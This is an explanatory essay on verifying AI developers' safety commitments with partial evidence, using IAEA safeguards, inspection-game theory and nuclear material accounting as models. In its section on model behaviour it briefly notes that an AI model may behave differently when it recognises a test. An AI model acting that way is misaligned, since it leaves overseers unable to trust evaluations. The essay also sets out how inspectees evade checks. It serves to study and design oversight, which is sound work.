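# Checking AI Developers' Commitments with Partial Evidence: What Treaty Verification Shows

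## What it means to check a promise without proof

Companies that build the most capable AI models promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, to keep safeguards running afterwards, to report serious incidents, and sometimes to limit or declare certain kinds of development. These are behavioural commitments, meaning promises about how a developer or its models will behave. Customers, insurers and governments want to know whether companies keep these commitments, but outsiders can see only some of the facts needed to tell. This is called partial observability.

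Governments have long had to check arms control promises without proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, carried out its first inspection in 1962. Its inspectors visit sites, measure samples of nuclear material and compare the results with the operator's records, but they cannot look everywhere. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) therefore rules out absolute assurance and aims for "credible assurances" that states are meeting their obligations.

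*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the parties to an agreement can assess each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a verification mechanism as one that gives a party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Neither definition requires certainty. Verification does not include enforcement, which begins after a checker finds a violation, and it cannot fix a badly chosen rule. For example, a checker may establish that a company trained a model using less computation than a set limit without learning whether the model is safe (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

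### Promises about conduct and promises about models

AI developers make promises about their own conduct, such as running safety tests before release, and about their models' behaviour, such as refusing to help build a weapon. A company can run every test it promised and still release a model that misbehaves, or skip the tests and release one that causes no trouble. Evidence about the model therefore does little to show whether the company ran the tests, and test records do not guarantee the model's behaviour.

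| Promise | What an outsider can see | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct: test before release | Published results, release date | Test conditions, omitted results, what managers knew when they decided to release |
| Conduct: report serious incidents | The reports, and incidents that victims or journalists notice | Incidents known only to staff |
| Conduct: declare large training runs | The declaration, and the rough size of known data centres | What the chips computed, and any run the company left out |
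| Model behaviour: refuse dangerous requests | Answers from the public product to the outsider's own questions | Answers to questions nobody tried, and the behaviour of versions used only inside the company |

Published information fills few of these gaps. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that it rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, the reasons to think the result holds more widely, or any way to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

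Anyone with access to a company's public product can question it to check promises about model behaviour, but Baker and colleagues give several reasons why this is not enough. The answers reveal nothing about a large deployment that the company keeps private. A dishonest company might also recognise the tester, for instance from the wording of the questions or the network address, and arrange for better answers. Finally, a model's behaviour does not show what caused it. If a model gives dangerous help, its safeguards may have been too weak from the start, or someone may have trained them away later, and only the second would necessarily break a promise to keep them in place.

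Unlike missiles or uranium, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Dong (2026) makes this point in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* and concludes that a one-off certificate is not enough. Developers also keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

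### Proof and partial evidence

A proof is a record or cryptographic certificate that settles whether a statement is true, provided that stated assumptions hold. Suppose a company computes a short digital fingerprint of a model file and gives it to a regulator. If the company later presents a different file for testing, the fingerprints will not match, and the regulator will know the file is different without having read the original. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes ways to extend this idea from files to computations, so that an outsider could confirm that an agreed test ran on the right model while the model stayed secret.

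These proofs depend heavily on their assumptions. One family of these techniques relies on security features built into AI chips. Harack considers the features probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. A proof also establishes only a narrow claim. A certificate that a particular model passed a particular test does not show whether the test measures the danger people care about, or whether the company has another model it never submitted.

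Partial evidence can make a violation more likely without establishing one. An employee's complaint, an odd reading on a data centre's power meter or an evasive answer in an interview could each have an innocent cause. The strength of such evidence depends on how much more often it would turn up if the company had broken its promise than if it had kept it. An observation that is equally common in both cases is no evidence either way, even if it looks suspicious.

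Even a regime built around proofs has to rely on judgements of probability. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme so that compliance follows logically once a checker has confirmed a short list of claims. They add that a real checker will never be completely certain of each claim, and might treat 90% confidence as enough. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* likewise recommends combining technical tools with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits, although the firm builds verification hardware and has a commercial interest in its success.

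### Declarations: correct and complete

Checking usually starts from a declaration, in which the inspected party reports on its own sites, materials, models or activities. The checker then assesses whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it says is true, and complete, meaning that it includes everything the party should have declared.

Confirming what someone has declared is different from finding what they left out. For example, a tax office can confirm a declared salary by asking the employer. But confirming every salary on the return won't show that the taxpayer has no second job paid in cash, because nothing on the return indicates where to look for one.

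The IAEA used to concentrate on nuclear material at declared facilities. Then undeclared material and activities came to light at undeclared locations, in states that had already agreed to put all their peaceful nuclear material under inspection. In 1993 the agency began a programme to get better at verifying that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to a model agreement under which states report more.

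Baker and colleagues adapted the IAEA's distinction to AI. In their scheme companies would declare the large collections of AI chips they own and what they used them for. A company that wanted to break the rules would then have four ways to do it:

- declare a false account of what its chips did;
- declare the truth and hope that nobody notices that the activity broke a rule;
- run undeclared work on declared chips;
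- run it on chips that it never declared.

Checking that a developer's declaration is accurate can expose false statements, but not data centres the developer has hidden. A sensible cheat will choose the least risky route, so the whole regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the chance of catching such a cheat is about 20%. This estimate is rough because hiding a data centre may cost too much to be worthwhile, and a company might spread a violation thinly over several routes.

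The wording of a promise determines how much work it takes to check. A checker can settle a positive claim, such as "We ran this test on this model," by confirming one declared event. A negative claim, such as "We have trained no model above this size," requires an account of every place where such training could have happened. Many of the commitments that matter most to outsiders are negative claims.

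### Two kinds of error

A checker with partial evidence can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The detection probability is the chance that the checks find a violation of a stated size, and the non-detection probability is the chance that they miss it. The false alarm probability is the chance that the checks indicate a violation when there was none. Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a missed violation a type II error.

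Suppose a small hotel orders 1,000 litres of heating oil at a time, and the owner checks each delivery with a tank gauge. The gauge's readings follow a bell curve centred on the true amount, with about two in three falling within 10 litres of it. A dishonest driver would keep back 20 litres. The owner must decide how large an apparent shortfall justifies a complaint.

| Owner complains if the gauge shows a shortfall above | Detection probability | Non-detection probability | False alarm probability |
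|---|---|---|---|
| 10 litres | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 20 litres | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 23 litres | 38% | 62% | 1% |

The owner cannot reduce both kinds of error by moving the line, because readings from full and short loads overlap. An apparent shortfall of 15 litres could come from either. A higher line flags fewer honest drivers but also misses more dishonest ones. The IAEA generally sets its false alarm probability at around 1% to limit the number of false leads its staff must investigate. As a result, it misses more violations wherever its measurements are poor.

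Better evidence can improve detection and reduce false alarms at the same time. If the owner averages four independent readings, the scatter halves. A line at 12 litres then gives a detection probability of about 95%, with false alarms below 1%. But averaging reduces only random error. If the gauge always reads 15 litres too high, averaging four readings won't remove that error.

Detection probability also depends on the size of the violation. With the original gauge and the line at 23 litres, the owner would catch a theft of 40 litres 96% of the time and a theft of 5 litres 4% of the time. A claim that a regime "detects cheating" therefore means little unless it includes the amount of cheating. Detection also depends on how often the owner measures. An owner who used the 10-litre line but measured a random half of deliveries would catch 42% of the 20-litre thefts instead of 84%.

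How strongly an alarm suggests cheating depends on how common cheating is. Suppose one delivery in ten is short, and the owner uses the 10-litre line on every load. Out of 1,000 deliveries, the owner will complain about 84 of the 100 short ones and about 143 of the 900 full ones. A complaint therefore raises the chance that the driver cheated from 10% to 37%, which is a good reason to look again but weak grounds for dismissing anyone. A clean reading lowers it to about 2%.

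Inspectors treat an alarm as the start of an inquiry. The IAEA classes a mismatch between records and observations as a discrepancy, which may have an innocent explanation. It classes a significant gap in the inventory or a refusal of access as a possible anomaly. Baker and colleagues propose similar graded responses for AI, starting with a request for clarification, moving to closer investigation and more intrusive checks, and ending with a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned or a partial penalty. A checker can use a more sensitive alarm when following up takes little effort.

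### How much certainty to require

One view is that governments should wait to set up a regime for AI developers until technical methods can verify compliance with near certainty. A company or country that restrains itself while a rival cheats undetected falls behind, and the danger remains. A weak check may also reassure people who ought to stay worried. Those who favour waiting can cite the limits of current tools. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on data centre computations were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, of which only the highest could rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

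The other view is that a known, limited chance of detection can be enough if serious consequences follow. The purpose of checking is then to make cheating a bad bet. The IAEA relies on this reasoning when it lists deterrence through the risk of early detection among its objectives, though it concedes that the level of deterrence is "essentially non-quantifiable". Supporters add that cruder methods are available sooner. Scher and Thiergart find that, given substantial political will, greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Dong, who wants much stronger technical proof, also observes that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without first trusting each other.

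The disagreement depends partly on how much harm a single undetected violation could do. A 50% chance of detection is poor protection against an act that needs to succeed only once, but a company that must repeat a violation through five independent checks, each with that same chance of detection, has about a 3% chance of escaping every time. The second view also requires knowing the chance of detection, which is mostly unknown for AI. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work as unclear.

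Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Game theorists have worked out how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Nuclear material accountants have decades of data on what their measurements can and cannot detect. Histories of inspections, cheating by states and treaty negotiations show how well partial checks worked and how much doubt governments accepted. Economists have tested in field experiments whether audits change what firms do. The evidence on AI includes technical studies of what outsiders could observe and a short record of how companies have treated their existing promises.

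## Game theory: when a limited chance of being caught deters cheating

Whether a limited chance of detection deters cheating depends on what a cheater could gain and lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, models this problem as an inspection game between an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee, a party that must follow a rule but may gain by breaking it. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first such models to the 1960s, when researchers were studying how to check a ban on nuclear tests. As *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the term, inspections deter if the inspectee expects to do worse by cheating than by complying.

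### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a party gains G if it cheats and escapes detection, and loses L if the inspector catches it. Both amounts are measured against compliance, which counts as zero. If the detection probability is p, the average result of cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL.

Cheating has a positive expected value when p, the chance of being caught, is below the deterrence threshold of G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss from being caught. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is G/(G + 9G), or 10%. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, it is G/(G + G/4), or 80%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so a fine that deters a small firm may not deter a large one with more to gain.

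This calculation assumes that a cheater who is caught gives up the gain, which is often impossible. A company that skips a promised safety test may reach the market months before its rivals, and a later fine does not undo that lead. Such a cheater keeps G whether or not it is caught and loses L with probability p, for an average gain of G − pL. Deterrence then requires p to exceed G/L. If L is smaller than G, no probability of detection is high enough to deter cheating, because the cheater gains more than it loses even if it is always caught.

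| Loss if caught | Threshold if the cheater forfeits the gain | Threshold if the cheater keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 11% |
| 2 times the gain | 33% | 50% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 100% |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | None: cheating always pays |

Whether a cheater who is caught keeps the gain matters a great deal when penalties are light, but little when they are heavy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to data protection rules. A firm that ignores the rules keeps the money it saved even if it is caught, so firms comply only if compliance costs less than the total penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

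In other cases the gain builds up until someone finds the violation. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) models an inspectee that gains a fixed amount for each period of undetected cheating and receives a penalty at the end. In one example, a full stocktake at the end of the year reveals any violation, and the inspector can also make one surprise visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The inspector does best by choosing those dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A cheater who has to fix a starting date in advance can then expect at most 11/6 quarters, about five and a half months, before detection. The penalty deters cheating if it outweighs the gains from that time. A second surprise visit cuts the expected time to four months, so a smaller penalty is enough.

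### Why inspections must be random

So far p has been a fixed number, but in practice the inspector decides when to inspect and the inspectee adapts. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee will comply, so the inspections turn up nothing and the inspector could save money by stopping. Once the inspector stops, the inspectee has a reason to cheat, which gives the inspector a reason to start again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out the general result that, with any pair of fixed choices, one side would do better by switching. In the only stable outcome, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random with particular probabilities.

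In the simplest version, where an inspection always exposes cheating, the inspector inspects with probability G/(G + L), where G is the inspectee's gain from undetected cheating and L is its loss if caught. At that rate, the inspectee does equally well by cheating or complying. The inspectee cheats just often enough to make inspections worth their cost. If an inspection costs 1 and prevents a harm of 20 whenever it finds cheating, it is worthwhile once the chance of cheating passes 5%, so the cheating rate settles at 5%. Raising the penalty in this game lets the inspector inspect less often but doesn't reduce cheating, because the cheating rate depends on the cost of inspecting and the harm prevented.

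Early work studied how to ration inspections over time. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The other side would test between inspections if the timetable were predictable, so Dresher worked out the best random schedule. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other's gain. An inspector who catches a violation would still have preferred compliance, because a violation means the inspections failed to deter it. Maschler also allowed the inspector to announce a random schedule in advance.

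Later researchers added the uncertainties of real inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspectee can manipulate to hide a violation. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty studied inspections in which early detection matters. Bernhard von Stengel extended Dresher's game to cover an inspectee who may cheat several times and an inspector who never learns about violations that went undetected.

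### One inspection in four periods

A small case of the game in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows how such a schedule works. The inspector has one inspection to use in four periods. The inspectee can violate the rule once, and sees each inspection as it happens. An inspection always catches a violation committed in the same period. The inspectee gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught, a penalty factor of 1. For now, whatever one side gains the other loses.

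The solution works backward from the last period. If the inspector still has the inspection in that period, the inspector uses it, and the inspectee complies and gains zero.

With two periods left, let p be the chance that the inspector inspects now. An inspectee who violates now has an expected gain of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. One who waits can violate freely in the last period if the inspector has just used the only remaining inspection, and has to comply otherwise, so the expected gain from waiting is p. The inspector's best schedule makes these two gains equal. Setting 1 − 2p = p gives p = 1/3, and the inspectee's expected gain is also 1/3.

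With three periods left, waiting is worth 1 to the cheater if the inspector inspects now and 1/3 if not. If the inspector inspects now with probability p, cheating now and waiting have equal expected gains when 1 − 2p = p + (1 − p)/3, which gives p = 1/4 and an expected gain of 1/2. With four periods left, the same calculation gives p = 1/5 and an expected gain of 3/5.

| Periods left | Chance of inspecting now, if the inspection is unused | Inspectee's expected gain |
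|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The value of the whole game to the inspector is therefore −0.6. Before the game begins, the inspection has a 20% chance of falling in each of the first three periods and a 40% chance of falling in the last.

One inspection does not deter this inspectee, and a heavier penalty would not fully solve the problem. Even with a penalty nine times the gain, von Stengel's formula still gives the inspectee an expected gain of 3/13, or about 0.23. The inspectee can wait until the inspector has no inspections left and then cheat safely. To deter cheating throughout, the inspector therefore has to keep some chance of inspection until the end or hide how many inspections remain.

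Von Stengel proved that the inspector's best probabilities of inspecting don't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. This is useful because an inspector usually doesn't know how much undetected cheating has already happened.

An inspector with few inspections should sometimes use one early. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe a polluter who must dispose of a truckload of toxic waste each day for 20 days. Dumping a load in the river costs 1 if an inspector is watching and nothing otherwise, while legal disposal costs 1/2. Even an inspector with only one inspection for the whole period should use it on the first day with probability 1/2. The polluter will have another load tomorrow whatever happens today, so each day the polluter faces the same choice between a certain cost of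 1/2 and an even chance of paying 1.

### Announcing the schedule in advance

When both sides choose at the same time, the inspectee can't settle on full compliance, because the inspector would then stop inspecting. The inspector can avoid this by publicly committing to a random inspection schedule and keeping to it. If the announced probability of inspection is slightly above the deterrence threshold, the inspectee's best reply is to comply every time. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The inspectee can't make a matching announcement because, as Maschler pointed out, a party that has promised to follow a rule can't openly threaten to break it.

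Von Stengel's results show how much commitment can help the inspector in the four-period game. Suppose the inspector now loses half as much from a caught violation as from a missed one, since even a caught violation is a failure of deterrence. Without commitment, the inspectee breaks the rule at some point with a probability of about 94%, and the inspector's expected loss is 0.86. If the inspector instead commits to the same probabilities of 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3, the inspectee complies until the inspection has been used. A violation then happens only if the inspection falls before the last period, which has a 60% chance, and the inspector's expected loss drops to 0.60. The inspectee's expected gain is 0.6 either way.

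An inspector can also commit to a way of judging evidence. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, by Avenhaus and Okada (1992), the inspector announces beforehand which measurements will set off an alarm. They note that various international safeguards systems already use this principle.

Commitment is hard to keep up once everyone complies, because each inspection then looks like a waste of money, and an agency short of funds will be tempted to skip some. The inspected party also needs a way to confirm that the random draw that decides when to inspect is fair. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or another device with verifiable odds, and raises the possibility of writing an overall inspection frequency into a treaty instead of a fixed number of visits. A fixed frequency would also prevent the inspected party from waiting for the inspections to run out.

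### Dividing effort between several parties

An inspector watching two parties can split effort between them or pick one at random and inspect only that one. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) found in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* that the better choice depends on how detection improves with effort.

Suppose inspectors have two sites to cover. Full effort at one site gives a 60% chance of detecting a violation there, but half effort gives only 20%, perhaps because inspectors must complete a long series of measurements before any of them are useful. Dividing the effort equally then gives a 20% chance of detection at each site. Tossing a coin to decide which site gets the full effort raises this to 30%, because each site has an even chance of a full inspection. But if half effort gives a 45% chance, perhaps because a quick look reveals most problems, dividing the effort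 is better than tossing a coin, which still gives 30%. Avenhaus and Kilgour conclude that rules fixed in advance about how to distribute inspections can waste a good deal of effort.

Parties also differ in how much they want to cheat. If a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter one party but another requires 80%, applying the same probability to both may mean inspecting the first more than necessary or failing to deter the second. Avenhaus and Krieger recount a dispute at the IAEA, where administrators wanted to rely on technical detection figures for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem". Treating states differently according to their suspected motives would be politically difficult, but a uniform standard also involves a judgement about motives.

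### Several checks on the same violation

Most regimes use more than one check. If two independent checks have detection probabilities p1 and p2, both miss a violation with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so at least one detects it with probability 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2). For example, if one check has a 30% chance of detecting a violation and the other has a 20% chance, together they have a 44% chance.

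Repeating a check works the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and has an 80% chance of detecting a fault in a control they examine. The chance of finding any particular fault is 8/20 × 80%, or 32%, in one year and about 69% over three years.

The second figure holds only if each audit has an independent chance of finding a fault. Suppose instead that the audit method cannot reveal a fifth of faults, however often it is repeated. Three audits would then find a fault with a probability of about 63%, and no number of audits could raise that probability above 80%.

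The difference can be much larger when a regime depends on many moderately effective checks. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification for AI: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of finding a violation, the combined chance would be 88%. If all six always succeeded or failed together, it would be 30%. Some overlap is likely because whistleblowing and interviews both depend on people who know about the violation, so a small and loyal group of accomplices could defeat both. An inspector gains more from adding a check that fails for different reasons than from adding another of the same type.

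### The weakest route

Checks add up in this way only if they can detect the same act of cheating. A cheater who can choose between routes, such as misreporting what declared chips do or hiding a data centre, will take the least risky one, so the regime deters cheating only as well as it deters that route.

If all routes to cheating have the same gain, cost and penalty, spending more on a route that inspectors already watch well does not deter cheating any further. Extra inspections should go to the route where cheating is least likely to be caught, until detection there is as likely as on the next weakest route. Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013) analyse a similar contest, in which a violator chooses among several sites and an inspector divides limited resources between them.

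When some ways of cheating cost more than others, verification is weakest against the most profitable one, which may not be the least closely watched. Suppose a cheater gains 100 if undetected and loses 900 if caught. Misreporting costs nothing and carries an 8% risk of detection, so it yields an average profit of 92 − 72, or 20. Hiding a site carries only a 5% risk but costs 60, so it yields an average of 95 − 45 − 60, a loss of 10. The cheater will misreport, even though inspectors watch for misreporting more closely.

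A cheater might also split a violation across several routes. If three attempts each carry an independent 20% risk of detection, there is a 49% chance that at least one will be detected, so splitting the violation helps the cheater only if the smaller pieces are much harder to detect.

### How well the assumptions hold

**Known payoffs.** An outsider rarely knows how much a party would gain by cheating. If the loss from being caught is 9 and the gain turns out to be 3 rather than 1, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 10% to 25%. Avenhaus and Krieger accept that gains and losses can often be estimated only roughly, but reply that many of their models have a "robust" schedule, which is best whatever the payoffs. In their example of one surprise visit a year, the inspector should use the probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 whether or not the inspectee intends to cheat. If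 the penalty is high enough, a range of other schedules also deters cheating. The game theorist Marc Kilgour called this range the "cone of deterrence". Robust schedules are a good answer to how inspections should be scheduled, but whether even the best schedule deters cheating still depends on the ratio of penalty to gain. Several of the models with false alarms also have no robust schedule.

The basic model treats a company as a single rational decision-maker, but its managers may have different incentives. A company that would lose nine times what it could gain is deterred by a 10% chance of being caught. A manager who would earn a large bonus by cheating, and at worst lose a quarter of that amount, is deterred only by an 80% chance. The company may therefore break a promise that its owners would have wanted to keep. Extensions of the model mostly add more parties rather than describe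 conflicts within one. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) uses a game with many states, and *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) considers a large number of inspectees who influence each other. Field experiments are needed to find out how real firms and taxpayers respond to audits.

The threshold G/(G + L) is correct only if detection always leads to the loss L. If only a fraction s of detections are punished, and an unpunished cheater keeps the gain G, the threshold must be divided by s. With a loss nine times the gain, it doubles from 10% to 20% if half of detected violations go unpunished. If only one in ten is punished, it reaches 100%, and better detection can no longer deter cheating. Only the historical record can suggest how large s is.

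If cheating gains a party G when undetected and loses it L when caught, the chance of detection needed to deter it is G/(G + L), assuming no false alarms. But an honest party that expects false accusations has less reason to stay honest. Avenhaus and Okada account for this by raising the threshold to (G + fα)/(G + L), where α is the probability of a false alarm and f is its cost to an honest party. If the loss is nine times the gain, a false alarm costs five times the gain, and an honest party has a one-in-five chance of suffering one, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. If a false alarm costs only a tenth of the gain, because the inspector begins with a simple request for clarification, the threshold rises only to 10.2%.

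Even when all these assumptions hold, the threshold shows only whether cheating is worthwhile, not how well the checks protect others if someone cheats anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to hold back AI development, either of which could advance in secret. Inspectors have a limited time to catch a secret advance, and more intensive checking raises their chance of doing so. In the worked example, a detection probability of about 32% is enough to make cheating no better than cooperation. A country that cheated at that level of checking would still succeed about 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would require checking roughly six times as intensive.

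More checking also increases the burden of verification, and in this model a country will refuse to join if that burden exceeds what it gains from cooperation. The level of checking therefore has to be high enough to deter cheating and low enough for both countries to accept, and for some pairs of countries no such level exists.

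## How nuclear accounting sets and misses its detection goals

A deterrence threshold is useful only if the inspector can estimate the real detection probability and compare it with the threshold. The IAEA can do this for part of its work, because inspectors can count, weigh and sample nuclear material. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise to keep their civil nuclear material out of bombs. The IAEA checks the narrower claim that nobody has removed enough material for a bomb without inspectors finding out in time. To test this, the agency had to choose an amount of material, a deadline for detecting its removal and a probability of detection.

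### An amount and a deadline

The amount is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It allows for material lost in processing. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, while fuel for power stations typically contains about 4%.

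The deadline, or timeliness goal, is based on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested the rest of the weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
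| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either of these inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

An expert advisory group proposed the first numerical detection goals in 1977. The IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). Cochran argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large, because a skilled designer could make a small bomb with far less.

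Cochran also finds the one-month goal too long, because shaping metal into bomb parts takes only 7–10 days. In 1945, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, which is consistent with that estimate. At the same time, Cochran finds a month too short for diplomacy to stop a state that has already taken the material. Shortening the goal would not solve this second problem, because a state with plutonium metal could finish the parts before governments agreed on a response, however quickly inspectors raised the alarm.

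The one-year deadline for low-enriched uranium has a similar weakness when a state owns enrichment plants. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, cite a 2012 estimate that Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in 73 days. That deadline would have been useless there, but inspectors were visiting about every two weeks.

### How many containers to check

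The IAEA plans its checks of stored material around three verification levels, which give a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection. It uses the higher levels for material that could be used directly in a bomb. The chosen level determines how many items inspectors must examine.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To remove a significant quantity, a thief would have to empty at least four. If inspectors check a fraction f of the containers at random, each empty one escapes with a probability of about 1 − f, and all four escape with a probability of about (1 − f)⁴. Setting this equal to the acceptable chance of a miss gives the IAEA's formula:

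n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here n is the number of containers to check, N is the number in the store, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the smallest number of containers the thief must tamper with. Inspectors round n up.

| Verification level | β | Containers to check, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 20% | 0.8 | 55 |
| Medium, 50% | 0.5 | 160 |
| High, 90% | 0.1 | 438 |

Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% nearly triples the number of checks. Larger stores also require more checks, because a bomb needs the same amount of plutonium however large the store is. A store of 10,000 such containers would require 4,377 checks for a 90% chance. If the IAEA adopted Cochran's smaller quantity of about 1 kg, the thief would need to open only one container, and inspectors would have to check 900 of the original 1,000 for the same chance.

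A thief can also take a little from many containers. A random sample is then more likely to include one of them, but the small loss from each is harder to detect.

| Taken from each container | Containers affected | Checks for a nominal 90% chance | Shortfall the instrument must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 4 | 438 | 100% |
| 1 kg | 8 | 251 | 50% |
| 200 g | 40 | 56 | 10% |
| 20 g | 400 | 6 | 1% |

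The last two columns show why the IAEA combines methods. Inspectors might run a quick radiation test on hundreds of containers to find empty ones, and send samples from a few to a laboratory to find small shortfalls.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every tampered container they check. The IAEA points out that its actual detection probability may therefore be lower than the nominal level. If the instrument detects an emptied container only 80% of the time, checking 438 containers gives about an 82% chance of detection instead of 90%. If it does so only 50% of the time, the chance falls to about 63%. The drop is much larger for small shortfalls. If an instrument detects a missing 1% only 10% of the time, checking the planned six containers gives about a 22% chance of detection.

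### Material unaccounted for

Counting containers works for sealed items such as fuel rods. In plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid, the amount changes form and location all day, and operators have to keep accounts as a bank does. At the end of each period, usually a year, they clean out the equipment, measure everything present and compare it with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

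MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, a plant might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 2,000 kg and ship 1,900 kg. The books then show 600 kg. If the operator finds only 594 kg, the MUF is 6 kg. A plant that handles only sealed items should have a MUF of zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the IAEA expects some difference every time. The MUF can also be negative, which means an apparent gain.

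Whether a MUF of 6 kg is suspicious depends on its standard error, the typical size of the error that measurement alone would produce. Suppose the standard errors are 7 kg for the year's receipts, 7 kg for its shipments and 1 kg for each of the two stocktakes. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the MUF is √(49 + 49 + 1 + 1), or 10 kg, and a MUF of 6 kg is not suspicious. If the IAEA accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would raise an alarm when the MUF exceeded about 16 kg, and would detect a theft of 8 kg only 20% of the time.

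A state that wants to remove plutonium can exploit measurement error. In what the IAEA calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for), the operator takes the material and keeps honest records of what remains. The missing amount appears in the MUF, and the operator hopes inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. Inspectors can detect this only if the MUF is large compared with its standard error.

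The operator can instead falsify the records. It takes 8 kg and leaves the books unchanged, so the MUF stays at zero but some containers hold less than the amount on their labels. Inspectors can detect this only by measuring those containers themselves and comparing the results with the operator's figures. The IAEA calls this method "diversion into D", where D is the statistic that adds up these differences.

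Each method evades the check designed for the other, so inspectors need both checks. They also need to watch the entries that an operator can use to adjust the balance, such as plutonium discarded as waste. An operator who claims to have discarded 8 kg more than it did can remove 8 kg and still report a MUF of zero. This lie is hard to detect because waste is hard to measure. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25% when closing the balance for a waste store, compared with 0.5% for a plant making plutonium fuel.

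### One bomb's worth in a large plant

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. They are the hardest case for accounting because a large one handles about a thousand bombs' worth of plutonium a year. Kuperman and colleagues describe a plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1%. The smallest loss its accounts could reliably reveal is 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

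Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first made this calculation in 1990, for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula as 3.29 times the relative uncertainty times the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakes. The factor is 3.29, or twice 1.645, because the alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard errors above zero to keep false alarms to 5%, and a loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold to be caught 95% of the time.

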